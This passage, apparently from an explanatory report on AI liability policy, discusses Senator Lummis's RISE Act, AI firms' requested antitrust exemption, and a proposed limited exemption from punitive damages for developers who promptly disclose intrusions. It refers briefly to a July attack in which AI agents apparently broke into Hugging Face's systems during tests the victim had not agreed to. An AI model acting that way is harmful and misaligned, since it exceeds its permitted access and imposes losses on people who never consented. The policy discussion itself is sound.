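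Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, proposed in June 2025, would instead protect developers from some civil claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems for clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. The protection would not cover reckless or wilful misconduct. It also would not have covered the July attack, because no professional was using the agents for a client.

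AI companies have also sought an exemption from antitrust law, and critics sometimes discuss that exemption alongside liability. Hawley rejected the request at the September hearing and accused AI executives of saying that their product was out of control but "we're not responsible for it." An exemption could let rival developers agree on safety measures without breaking antitrust law, but it would not stop Hugging Face from suing over a break-in.

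Lawmakers could use a limited exemption to encourage disclosure. A developer that reported an intrusion within days, preserved its records and helped the victim could be exempt from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct. It would still have to pay for the victim's losses. A complete exemption would be much harder to justify, because victims would bear the losses from tests they had neither chosen nor known about.
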